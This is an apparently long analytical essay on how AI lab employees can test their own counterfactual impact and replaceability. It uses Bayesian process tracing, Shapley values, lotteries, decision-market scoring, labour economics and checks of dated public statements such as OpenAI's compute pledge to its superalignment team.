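| Doubly decisive | The claim is confirmed and its rivals fail | The claim fails | In a complete record of why each member voted as they did, the prototype changed enough votes to alter the result |

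Few companies keep records good enough for the last test. Collier warned against applying the categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum recommended newer methods that treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. These methods use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose the researcher finds minutes in which the committee adopts their wording. They judge that they had a 40% chance of finding such minutes if their effort made the difference and a 5% chance if it didn't, so the minutes are eight times as likely in the first case. The initial 29% chance is equivalent to odds of 20 to 50, or 0.4. Multiplying by eight gives odds of 3.2, which is a probability of 3.2 / (1 + 3.2), or 76%. If the researcher had looked for such minutes and found different wording, the odds would have been multiplied by 0.60/0.95, and the probability would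 have fallen only to 20%. Finding a smoking gun typically raises the probability much more than failing to find one lowers it.

The factor of eight is a judgement, and the researcher may be tempted to make it larger. A factor of three would give 55%, and a factor of 20 would give 89%. The 5% may also be much too low. A company that was going to adopt the test anyway would still have needed wording for its policy, and the researcher, having built a prototype, was an obvious person to supply it. If there would have been a 30% chance of their wording appearing in the minutes even then, the minutes raise the probability only from 29% to 35%. Borrowed wording is strong evidence that the researcher contributed, but it is strong evidence of counterfactual impact only if a company that would have adopted the test anyway would rarely have borrowed it. It would be stronger evidence if the committee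 had voted against the test and then reversed its decision after seeing the prototype.

Now suppose the researcher finds a draft of the release policy dated 10 December 2026. It already requires the test, in nearly the same words. The researcher began work in January, so their effort can't have caused the draft, and the wording in the minutes probably came from the draft. The minutes are no longer evidence for the researcher's claim, so the odds return to 0.4. The draft is also evidence against the claim. Companies sometimes abandon drafts, so the researcher might put the chance of finding one like this at 1% if the effort made the difference and 20% if it didn't. The odds fall to 0.02, and the probability to about 2%.

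The researcher might still have saved a requirement that someone wanted to cut, or brought its adoption forward by a few months. Each is a new claim that needs its own evidence, such as a March version without the requirement and a May version in which it reappears.

It is safer to decide in January what evidence each explanation would leave, before looking for it. If the colleague who first suggested the test was going to succeed anyway, committee members might support the idea in messages sent before April, when the researcher plans to finish the prototype. If the company acted to satisfy a regulator, a lawyer's memo might recommend the test. The researcher should look for this evidence as hard as they look for their own wording. They also shouldn't count the same evidence twice, for example by treating an announcement copied from the minutes as separate evidence.

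### Contribution analysis

People who evaluate aid programmes and other public projects have a related method for piecing together a whole chain of events. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, recommended it for cases in which an experiment isn't practical. The evaluator writes down how the programme should produce its results, then checks whether events followed that path and what else could explain them. An online textbook from BCcampus lists Mayne's six steps, which the researcher could apply as follows:

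1. *Set out the question.* Did the prototype help to get the test into the release policy?
2. *Describe the expected path, its risks and the rival explanations.* The prototype finds a hidden ability that older tests missed, the head of testing tells the committee, and the committee requires the test. The rivals include the colleague's campaign and pressure from a regulator.
3. *Gather evidence for each step.* This might include the prototype's results, the head of testing's slides and the minutes.
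4. *Write the claim and the best challenges to it.* There may be no evidence, for instance, that the committee discussed the slides.
5. *Look for more evidence where the claim is weakest.* The researcher could ask two committee members separately what they remember, and do it within days.
6. *Revise the account.*

The method is also useful when an effort fails. If the prototype impressed the head of testing, who then never mentioned it to the committee, the researcher learns which step failed. They could not have learned that from a squared gap of 0.49.

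Contribution analysis usually leads to a more modest conclusion than "it would not have happened without me". In a later brief that BetterEvaluation summarises, Mayne argued that a programme makes a difference if it is a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the result. A prototype could meet this standard even if another package, such as the colleague's campaign and a regulator's letter, would have produced the same rule. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges that evaluators now use the method in such varied ways that it is unclear which kinds of claims it can support. The researcher can use contribution analysis to explain how their work helped, but still needs the without-me estimate to judge how much less likely adoption would have been without that work.

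### Shared causes

Suppose two researchers each write a memo against a risky launch, and the company cancels it. Either memo alone would have been enough, but the launch would have gone ahead if neither had been written. Each researcher therefore had zero counterfactual impact, although together they stopped the launch, as with the five objectors when three would have been enough.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Each member's credit is the change they make by joining, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time. Whichever of the two authors joins first gets full credit, because their memo stops the launch and the other's adds nothing. Each author comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

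For a group *N* of *n* people, the formula is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where φ<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s share, *v*(*S*) is what a set of people *S* would achieve by themselves, and the sum covers every set that leaves out person *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the people in *S* join before *i*.

The two measures can disagree in either direction. The third row of the table shows how the researcher and the colleague might share the credit for the test if its chance of adoption was 10% with neither of them working on it, 50% with only one, and 70% with both.

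| Case | Each person's counterfactual impact | Each person's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either memo is enough | 0 | 1/2 |
| The company needs both memos | 1 | 1/2 |
| The researcher and the colleague promote the test | 20 percentage points | 30 percentage points |

Shapley values always add up to the group's total effect, which is 60 percentage points in the last row, but they don't always divide it equally. If a company would adopt a rule only after a regulator's letter and at least one of two memos, the regulator's share is two-thirds and each memo's author gets one-sixth. In the same case, the regulator's counterfactual impact is 1 and each author's is zero.

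Someone deciding whether to write the next memo needs to know its counterfactual impact, meaning what would change if they didn't write it, given what other people are likely to do. The Shapley value is a way to divide credit, for example when a manager splits a bonus, and it can mislead someone choosing what to work on. It may give an employee a respectable share of the credit for joining a campaign that would certainly have succeeded without them.

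However, two employees who each plan to write a memo against a launch could make a serious mistake if they consider only their own counterfactual impact. If each learns that the other's memo would be enough to stop the launch and decides to do something more useful, neither will write one and the launch will go ahead. They should decide jointly, asking what the two of them would change together and agreeing who will write. The same applies to a group of employees considering whether to resign.

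Calculating a Shapley value also requires estimating outcomes that never happened. With two people, the researcher needs an outcome for each of four combinations of who acts and who doesn't. With five people there are 32 combinations, and only one of them occurs.

### Choosing proposals by lot

An employee can test their estimates of what would have happened without them by leaving some of their choices to chance. Suppose a researcher has eight worthwhile proposals and time to promote four. For each one, they write down how likely the company is to adopt it with their effort and without it. They then pick four at random to promote and leave the rest alone. At the end of the year, they check the estimates with their effort against the four proposals they promoted, and the estimates without it against the other four. METR did something similar when it randomly chose which tasks the developers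 it studied could use AI for.

The researcher can also use the lottery to estimate their average effect. If the company adopts three of the four proposals they promoted and two of the four they left alone, the difference is 25 percentage points, but the standard error is about 33 points, so the true effect could easily be zero or much larger. If the true rates were 70% and 50%, the researcher would need about 90 proposals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One person will never have that many, but ten colleagues who each entered nine proposals a year would together have enough in two years.

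Even a few outcomes can suggest that the estimates are wrong. If the researcher gives each of four proposals they did not work on a 20% chance of adoption, and the company adopts three, they have probably been underestimating what happens without their help. If the estimates were right and the proposals independent, three or more would be adopted less than 3% of the time.

The lottery works only if the researcher leaves the proposals that lose the draw alone, even in casual conversation. The proposals should also be separate enough that promoting one doesn't help or hurt another, for example by using up a manager's patience. Anything that could prevent serious harm should stay out of the lottery. The researcher gives up least by using a lottery when they couldn't have promoted everything anyway, or when the choice is minor, such as whether to make a request in person or by message.

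A lottery also prevents an error about what "without me" means. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the error with Covid-19. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths in a year when the government orders people to wear them than in a year when it doesn't, because governments are more likely to give that order when an outbreak is bad. The gap between the two forecasts is therefore not the effect of the order. Similarly, the researcher might abandon a proposal only when it looked hopeless, or only when it was sure to succeed. Their estimate of how likely the company is to adopt a proposal they have abandoned will then partly reflect their reasons for abandoning it.

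Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to assume instead that the government acts at once, with everything else unchanged. An employee can do the same by imagining that they are barred, by a coin toss on the day of the forecast, from working on the proposal until the due date. The ban has to last until the due date because someone who decides to do nothing in January may change their mind in March, and an estimate of what would happen without them that allows for this will understate the difference they make.

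### Scoring rules for choices

Without a lottery, an employee can exaggerate their influence without lowering their score by giving low estimates for what would have happened without them. Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each option before someone chooses one. These markets usually score only the forecasts about the chosen option.

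In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two programmers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives programmer A a 60% chance and programmer B an 80% chance. An expert, who earns money for improving the market's forecasts, thinks A's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about B. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, nobody scores the improved forecast for A, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert pretends that B has less than a 70% chance, the manager hires A, who is actually less likely to finish on time, and the expert can expect a reward for correcting the forecast for A.

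In Chen and colleagues' solution, the decision maker chooses partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, and divides the expert's score by the chosen option's probability. Unlikely options are chosen less often but count for more when they are, and these two effects cancel out. The expert's expected score therefore doesn't depend on which option the decision maker prefers, so the expert has no reason to distort the choice.

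Suppose the researcher lets a random number generator decide whether to work on the test, with a 90% chance of yes. They divide the squared gap by 0.9 if the answer is yes and by 0.1 if it is no. With honest estimates of 70% and 50%, the expected penalty is

0.9 × (0.21 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.25 / 0.1) = 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46.

If the researcher believed the outcome had a 50% chance of happening without them but wrote 20% to look more influential, the expected penalty would rise to 0.55. Any other figure besides 50% would also raise it.

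But a single result can be misleading. The penalty is 0.10 if the generator picks yes and the company adopts the test, and 2.5 if it picks no and the company adopts the test anyway, although both estimates may have been perfect. The average would stabilize over many proposals, but an employee has only a few.

Chen and colleagues proved that no rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy in such a market if some option has no chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out the drawback that the decision maker must sometimes take an option that looks worse. For the researcher, this means neglecting one good proposal in ten. A 99% chance of yes would neglect fewer, but it would multiply the penalty by 100 whenever the answer was no.

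### Simulated worlds and other people's estimates

Tests of this kind take years to produce results at a real company. In a computer game, a researcher can save the game, change one thing and play on. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, used this idea in a programme called FOCUS. Intelligence analysts often review a failure and conclude that a different method would have prevented it. According to *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was little evidence that the lessons people drew from these reviews were usually right. To evaluate methods for answering "what if" questions, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

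In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team took part, explained the choice of the strategy game *Civilization V*. The game is like real history in that it is complicated and partly random and early events shape later ones, but in the game an organiser can check what would have happened otherwise. Tetlock called it a "leap of faith" to expect that people who became good at reasoning about such games would also reason better about the real world.

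*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that IARPA also funded, in which teams of three spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 "what if" questions about simulated games. Including each member's earlier forecasts as well as their final ones improved the teams' scores by 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about what actually happened in the games worsened the scores by 0.0019. Both differences are tiny, but the second is a reason not to assume that someone with a good Brier score also makes good without-me estimates.

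More recently, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used the game Freeciv to build a similar test for AI systems. They copy a saved game, make a change such as adding 500 gold to a civilization's treasury, play the altered game and score the forecasts against the result. They present these trials as demonstrations rather than a full test. Because the outcome of a single replay may be luck, they suggest playing the same starting position many times and comparing each forecast with how often the event happens. That would come much closer to checking a 50% estimate directly. But Freeciv and its computer opponents follow fixed rules, whereas the members of a real committee can learn, bargain and change their minds.

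Karger and colleagues propose a way to score forecasts on real-world questions that nobody can ever settle. They divide people with good forecasting records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. In an experiment on questions that did have answers, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against actual outcomes, and both were more accurate than a third set of people who had no such incentive. Karger and colleagues then used the method to rank 13 American policies by their expected effect on Covid-19 deaths.

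A researcher who estimates how likely a result would be without them could ask a few colleagues to write down their own estimates before anyone knows the outcome. If the researcher says 50% and three well-informed colleagues say 65%, 70% and 80%, the researcher has probably overrated their own influence. Agreement would be less informative, because people at the same company may share the same mistakes.

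Rewarding people for matching each other also discourages them from using what only they know. In Karger and colleagues' example, each member of the other group has a 10% chance of discovering an obscure fact. In a group of 50, the chance that everyone misses it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster should take the fact into account. In a group of three, the chance is 73%, and the forecaster would do better to ignore the fact. An employee who consults three colleagues should therefore tell them the relevant facts first, if they are allowed to know them.

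### Forecasts with and without a chief executive

The economist Robin Hanson proposed three decades ago that companies use markets to estimate their share price if they dismissed the chief executive and if they didn't. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, pointed out in an earlier article that an ordinary market of this kind would mostly reflect the crisis that led to the dismissal. In September 2026, the company tried to avoid this problem by asking its AI system about an immediate decision by the board. For eight large companies, the system forecast earnings per share three years later if the board kept the chief executive, and if it began replacing them at once without a successor in mind.

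In FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, the forecast for every company was lower if the chief executive was replaced, but the gaps were small compared with the uncertainty. For Boeing, the median forecast was $7.13 a share if the chief executive stayed and $5.93 if the board replaced them. The 80% range for the first forecast was $0.57 to $14.10, so the $1.20 gap was about 9% of the range's width. The gap was between 5% and 12% of the width for every company except Tesla, where it was close to zero.

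When FutureSearch ran the same forecasts again, seven of the eight gaps stayed within about 30 cents of their earlier values. It took this as a reason to trust them, but a system can repeat the same mistake. The results also depended on what was being forecast. Replacing Tesla's chief executive made almost no difference to forecast earnings but lowered the median share price forecast from $430 to $320. In the earlier article, which named a willing successor for each company, some replacements had raised the forecast value. The actual earnings will be known in August 2029, but only for the course each company took, so they can't show whether the gaps were right.

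A gap that is small relative to the uncertainty may still be important. Boeing's was about 17% of its median forecast, which would matter a great deal to shareholders, but it would be very hard to detect from one company's results because so many other things affect earnings. An employee with far less power than a chief executive faces the same difficulty if they look for their influence in a company-wide result, such as the number of safety incidents in a year. They have a better chance of finding it in a decision close to their own work, where few people were involved and the minutes may show the reasons for the decision.

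## How can one test whether someone else would have done the job?

To judge the effect of holding a job at all, an employee must estimate the three unknowns in the replaceability formula: *p*, the chance that the company would fill the post; *r*, the replacement's output as a fraction of the employee's; and *s*, the fraction of the period the replacement would be at work. Employees can't observe their own replacement while they still hold the post, but they can record how the company copes when colleagues resign, posts stand empty or people go on leave.

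### Vacancies, runners-up, absences and successors

How long a post stays open is evidence about *p* and *s*. That period should run from the last person's final day until the successor can do the work unaided, which may be months after the successor signs a contract. The reason the post stayed open also matters. The researcher in the running example forecast that the company would fill two new posts on the evaluation team in 2027, but it didn't. If it advertised both and found nobody good enough, people on that team are hard to replace. If it froze hiring, the unfilled posts are weak evidence about the supply of candidates, but anyone who left the team during the freeze would probably have had no successor.

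A company can also fill a post quickly by moving someone from another team, which leaves a vacancy there. The employee should find out who took over the successor's old job, and keep asking until the chain ends with an outside hire or an empty post.

The best evidence about the effect of accepting a job is what happened to the runner-up, because the company would probably have offered that person the job next. A hiring manager may be willing to say how close the decision was and what the runner-up did afterwards. If the company hired both candidates, the employee displaced nobody and the company is one person larger. If the runner-up left AI, they would probably have returned to take the job had the employee refused it, so the industry would have been about the same size. If the runner-up joined a rival lab, they would have left the rival to take the job, and the industry would have been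 one person smaller unless the rival found somebody else. So a runner-up who now does the same work at a competitor is a sign that the employee was less replaceable for the industry than for the company. Applicants' names are confidential, so the record should contain only the manager's answer and stay on the company's systems.

An absence tests whether colleagues can cover the work. Before a month's leave, the employee can list ten tasks that will come due and predict, for each one, whether a colleague will do it, an AI agent will do it, or it will wait. The results can mislead in either direction. Colleagues may manage for a month by working late, which they couldn't do for a year, or they may postpone tasks they would have done if the employee were not coming back. A transfer to another team is a better test because the old team has to make permanent arrangements. Its members can still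 ask for help, so the employee should log their questions.

Evidence about a successor usually arrives too late for the person who left. However, most employees are themselves somebody's successor, and can compare their first year with their predecessor's last. They can also watch what happens when a colleague with a similar job leaves. In January 2028 the researcher might write these forecasts:

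| Observation | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy | If anyone leaves the evaluation team by 30 June 2028, a successor will be working there within 90 days. | 40% |
| Runner-up | Six months after the team next hires someone, its second choice will be working for a rival AI lab. | 50% |
| Absence | While I am on leave in April, the team will finish at least seven of the ten tasks on my list. | 75% |
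| Transfer | Three months after the colleague who runs the hacking test changes teams, the team will still run the test on every major model. | 80% |
| Successor | In their first six months, that colleague's successor will ask for more testing time at least once. The colleague asked twice in the past six months. | 30% |

If nobody leaves, the researcher marks the first forecast void instead of false. Of the five forecasts, the one about the runner-up matters to someone deciding whether to accept a job, and the others matter more to someone deciding whether to leave one. A person who was easy to replace as an applicant may be much harder to replace three years later, when they know the company's systems and have its trust.

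### The economics of one more worker

No employee can trace the whole chain of job changes that starts with the runner-up's next job. Economists instead ask how many more jobs of a certain kind exist, on average, when one more person becomes willing to do them. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains that the answer is between zero and one in the ordinary model of supply and demand. The newcomer lowers pay very slightly, so companies hire a little more and some other people choose different work.

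Suppose AI companies employ 1,000 researchers of a certain kind at $500,000 a year. If pay fell by 1%, the companies would want ten more of them, and 30 of the people willing to do the work would prefer something else. Now 40 newcomers arrive. A 1% fall in pay makes room for them, because the companies create ten jobs and 30 other people leave. Each newcomer has therefore added a quarter of a job on average, and lowered pay by $125. The general formula is

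extra jobs per newcomer = *e*<sub>d</sub> / (*e*<sub>d</sub> + *e*<sub>s</sub>)

where *e*<sub>d</sub> is the percentage by which companies' demand for workers rises when pay falls by 1%, and *e*<sub>s</sub> is the percentage by which the supply of willing workers falls. Here they are 1 and 3, which gives 0.25. Most single newcomers change nothing and a few tip a company into creating a post, so the fraction is an average.

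The answer is zero if the number of posts is fixed, as with training places for British barristers. It is above 0.5 if workers care strongly about the field and stay when pay falls, which 80,000 Hours thinks may be true of charities. Benjamin Todd suggested a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets. But hardly anyone has measured the two percentages for particular occupations, so an AI researcher can't look them up.

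Some employers don't seem to fit the supply-and-demand model. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he says hires everyone it finds who is good enough. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody's place, so they add close to one worker. A commenter called Paul objected that the firm must have set its standard somehow. If the standard depends on how crowded the sector is, each newcomer raises it slightly and somebody else eventually misses out, so the number of workers added again depends partly on supply and demand. 80,000 Hours still puts that number close to one for highly specialised jobs.

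An employee can use job advertisements to find out how their own company hires. If it closes an advertisement after one hire, it is probably filling a fixed number of posts. If it keeps the same advertisement open all year and hires whoever passes the interviews, it is closer to Kuhn's description. A suitable forecast is that the company will still be advertising for research engineers on 30 June 2028, even if it has hired five by then. Paul's objection concerns the whole sector over several years, so an employee can't test it with one company's advertisements.

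The model counts jobs and assumes that the people who might fill them are equally good, so it leaves out *r*. To estimate *r*, an employee needs evidence about what happens to the work when someone leaves.

### Studies of sudden losses

People often resign because their employer is in trouble, so if output falls after a resignation, both may have the same cause. To avoid this problem, economists have studied workers who disappeared for reasons unrelated to how their employers were doing.

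In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used German social security records to study about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers between 1980 and 2008. The workers were under 65, worked full-time at firms with 3 to 30 full-time staff, and had taken no long sick leave in the previous five years. The economists matched each firm that lost a worker with a similar firm where a similar worker had not died.

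In the first year after a worker's death, the firm had on average 0.34 fewer workers than it would otherwise have had. In the second year it had 0.12 fewer, and after that there was no detectable gap. Over the two years, the firm lost about five and a half months of one person's work. Firms hired only 0.71 extra workers over three years, partly because they kept more of their existing staff and partly because some of the people who died would have changed jobs anyway.

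The firms replaced people, but doing so was expensive. They raised the pay of the remaining staff by about 0.6% in the first year, apparently to keep them. From responses like this, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary, whereas employers in surveys usually put the cost of hiring and training at about a month's pay. The records lack suitable figures on revenue or productivity, so they can't show whether the new workers were as good as the old ones.

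An AI lab is much larger than these firms and attracts far more applicants, so it might fill an ordinary post faster, but it might take longer to fill one that requires a rare speciality. Jäger and colleagues found larger effects on pay where few people nearby did the same kind of work, although the difference could be due to chance. The finding most likely to hold at an AI lab is the general one that headcount recovers within a couple of years, but at considerable cost. An employee is therefore probably wrong to assume either that they would be replaced instantly or that their post would stay empty for good.

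Two studies of eminent scientists come closer to measuring the work itself. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed the coauthors of 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly, a total of 5,267 pairs of star and coauthor. The coauthors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 5% to 8% compared with that of similar scientists whose collaborators had lived. The decline took three or four years to become clear and did not reverse. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost about 12%, but those at the same institution as the star did no worse than those elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

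The later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, looked at whole fields and found that other people filled the gap. It examined the small research areas in which 452 eminent scientists had been working when they died. The scientists' former collaborators then published about 21% fewer papers in those areas than they otherwise would have, and everyone else published about 9% more. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so the total did not fall and may have risen slightly. The newcomers worked on the same central topics but drew on different ideas and rarely built on the eminent scientists' work. Their additional papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited.

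Someone who measured only the amount of research would have concluded that these scientists were replaceable, even though their deaths changed its direction. A worried employee at an AI lab also hopes to influence the direction of research, but these results may not apply there. University scientists choose their own problems, while a company can assign a project to somebody else the next day. Frontier AI is also a field where research needs so much capital that a few large teams do all of it, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to such fields.

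The third body of evidence concerns people who left at the same time. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Waldinger (2009), a draft of *Peer Effects in Science*, reported that 13% to 18% of physicists, chemists and mathematicians lost their posts, most of which the universities could not fill immediately. The published version, Waldinger (2012), found no sign that the scientists who stayed became less productive, even when they had lost outstanding colleagues in their own department.

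The dismissals still did damage. Waldinger estimated in *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) that losing 10% of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, even in the long run. Losing 10% of buildings and equipment to wartime bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect did not last. The remaining scientists carried on as before, but they and the newcomers did not make up for what the dismissed scientists would have produced.

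An AI lab could replace people more easily than a German university could replace the staff dismissed under the Nazis, because the lab can recruit worldwide and offer very high pay. It also depends more on expensive equipment, which stays behind when people leave. The dismissals are therefore little help in predicting the effect of one researcher's resignation. They are more relevant to a group thinking of leaving together, since a company that can replace one specialist in four months may be unable to replace a tenth of its specialists at once.

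### When the replacement is a model

These studies all assume that the replacement is a person, but at an AI lab, a model may now do part of the work instead. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published an account in September 2026 of how it uses AI to speed up its own research.

An AI agent that completes half of its tasks can't necessarily do half of a researcher's job. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, many parts of a job take longer than four hours, and someone has to check the results. The mix of work also matters. Suppose an employee spends 20 hours a week monitoring training runs, 12 writing code to serve models and eight in meetings about what to release. If agents could do 80% of the monitoring and 25% of the coding, they would do 19 of the 40 hours of work, but none of the meetings.

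Automation can make replacement almost immediate. If computing power limits a team's research more than headcount does, a departing employee's share of that power can go to colleagues and their agents the same afternoon. The departing employee's work may then continue while the post stays empty, so a long vacancy is no longer good evidence that someone was hard to replace. The employee should record what happened to the tasks as well as to the post. Similarly, a newcomer may add a job to the industry without adding much research, if agents would otherwise have done the work.

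This evidence also goes out of date quickly. Newer models can do work that older ones could not, so what happened during someone's leave in 2026 is a poor guide to what would happen in 2028. An employee can repeat the test every three months by giving an agent five of their own recent tasks, with the company's permission, and asking a colleague to judge the results without knowing who did them.

Influence over decisions is harder to automate. A model can find a flaw in a safety test or draft a memo against a launch, but the company chooses the model and its instructions, and the model can't resign in protest. Some people's opinions also carry weight because of who they are. Kahn reported that when OpenAI published its September account, its chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. A model able to do all of the chief scientist's research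 would not have drawn the same attention by writing the same words.

Automating routine work may weaken the employee's influence. Managers sometimes put up with a critic because losing them would be inconvenient, as with the ten worried employees Buck Shlegeris imagined. If agents can do the critic's daily work, the critic loses that protection. But if a company needs fewer people, each remaining employee may take part in more of its decisions. The researcher could test how far models are taking over the critic's role by forecasting whether, by 31 December 2028, the company will postpone a release because of a problem that an agent reported and no employee had raised.

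### Consistent treatment of harm and benefit

An employee may believe that someone else would do the harmful part of their job but nobody else would do the good part. Both beliefs can be true, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. A resigning employee can make the opposite mistake, believing that the company will struggle to replace their technical work but easily find someone else to argue for safety.

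The same person would take over both parts of the job on the same day, so *p* and *s* are the same for harm and benefit, and only *r* can differ. The earlier figures were a 90% chance of a hire and a replacement who is present for three-quarters of the first year. With those figures, if the replacement would do 90% as much harm but only 40% as much good, about 39% of the employee's harm that year and 73% of their good would not have happened without them. Even if the replacement would do exactly as much harm, about a third of the employee's harm would not have happened without them, because the post would be empty for some months and the company might never fill it. To call all of the harm replaceable, the employee would have to show that the company was certain to fill the post at once, or that the successor would have been even better at the harmful work.

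*r* can legitimately differ because a successor may have the same skill but different aims. Two engineers might train a model equally well, but only one might report a worrying result that nobody had asked about. The life scientists' successors likewise kept up the volume of research but changed its direction.

An employee can rely on the argument from different aims only if their job leaves room for those aims to matter. Someone whose manager decides every task will do much the same work whatever they believe. The likely successor must also care less about safety than the employee does. That is plausible on a team that makes models more powerful, but less so on a safety team, where most applicants probably share the employee's worries. The argument is therefore most convincing in the jobs that do most to speed up development, where the harm is also greatest. A successor could also turn out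 to be more cautious, because an employee who has gradually come round to the company's views, and misremembers how worried they used to be, might be less willing to object than a newcomer.

To find out, the employee can look through the log for occasions when caution had a cost, such as a delayed result or an argument with a manager, and check how colleagues in similar jobs handled the same situation. If three out of four colleagues also objected, the employee's aims are not unusual enough to support the argument. A more direct test is to forecast the harm and the benefit separately before a change of job. Suppose the researcher on the evaluation team will move to another team on 1 July 2028. Until now they have supplied test tasks that help other teams to train models, which they consider harmful, and they have insisted on 14 days of testing before each release. They might write:

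| Event, between 1 July and 31 December 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| The evaluation team supplies test tasks to the teams that train models. | 90% |
| Someone on the evaluation team objects in writing whenever a major model is due for release after less than 14 days of testing. | 35% |

If the test tasks keep coming after the researcher leaves but the objections stop, the researcher has some evidence that their harmful contribution was replaceable and that their beneficial one was much harder to replace. Before accepting this, they should use process tracing to check for other causes, such as a new manager who discourages objections. If a successor objects as often as the researcher did, the company could replace both contributions. If the test tasks stop coming, the researcher was contributing more to dangerous development than they had believed.

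## What do dated public statements by AI lab staff show when checked?

Resignation letters, posts about new jobs and company promises are partial records of impact. They are dated, and their writers can't quietly change them later. They usually lack probabilities and estimates of what would have happened without the writer, and their writers have colleagues, lawyers and journalists in mind. But outsiders can check some of these statements against later events, and have little other evidence.

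### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the computing power the company then had, spread over four years. Ten months later both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team, according to The Next Web's history of the company's safety teams. The team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to the newsletter Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation.

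The promise specified an amount and a period but no schedule. If OpenAI meant to set aside a fifth of its 2023 computing power from the start, it delivered a tenth of that or less. If it meant to build up to a fifth over four years, a low share in the first year did not break the promise, but OpenAI then closed the team with 38 months left. The reported 1% to 2% might instead be a share of OpenAI's larger 2024 total, but even 2% of that would equal a fifth of the 2023 total only if OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold in ten months.

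It is harder to say why the team got so little computing power. It may not have needed more, or OpenAI may have been short of chips for its products. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, which is evidence against the first explanation. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported at the time. The team may also have lost support after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. An outsider would need OpenAI's usage figures and its replies to the team's requests to tell these explanations apart.

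Someone who joined the team because of the promise could have tested it within months. They might have forecast that from October to December 2023 the team would use at least 5% of the computing power OpenAI had in July. If the forecast failed, they would have known by January to stop relying on the promise or to ask the leadership for a schedule.

OpenAI has since closed other safety teams. Its AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and its Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks. An employee who expects to have influence through a team should estimate how likely the team is to survive the year. This list is a poor basis for that estimate because it leaves out the teams that survived. A team's work can also continue after the team closes.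 OpenAI gave the Preparedness team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 post about leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic is close to the starting position that an employee should write down before taking a job. Carlsmith was going to help write the constitution, Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave. The post includes an argument that this work may have limited value, because most of the danger may come from models that disobey such a document, however good it is. Carlsmith thought AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, was unsure that Anthropic was the best place to help, and wanted to find out by working there. Carlsmith was also wary of any case for joining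 that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at great cost to its business.

Carlsmith said that being unable to do roughly the desired amount and kind of public writing would be "a strong reason to leave" Anthropic. The company would have to approve anything Carlsmith published about the job itself, but Carlsmith could otherwise write freely in a personal capacity.

This resembles a stopping threshold, a result at which an employee has decided in advance to change role, change method or leave. But it has no number or date, and other reasons can outweigh a strong one. Carlsmith does not appear to have said since then whether the arrangement has worked. Outsiders can count the essays Carlsmith publishes, but not the ones Carlsmith was too busy to write or dropped to avoid trouble. A stricter version might have required six essays on AI risk by the end of November 2026 and a private note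 of every idea Carlsmith abandoned because of the job.

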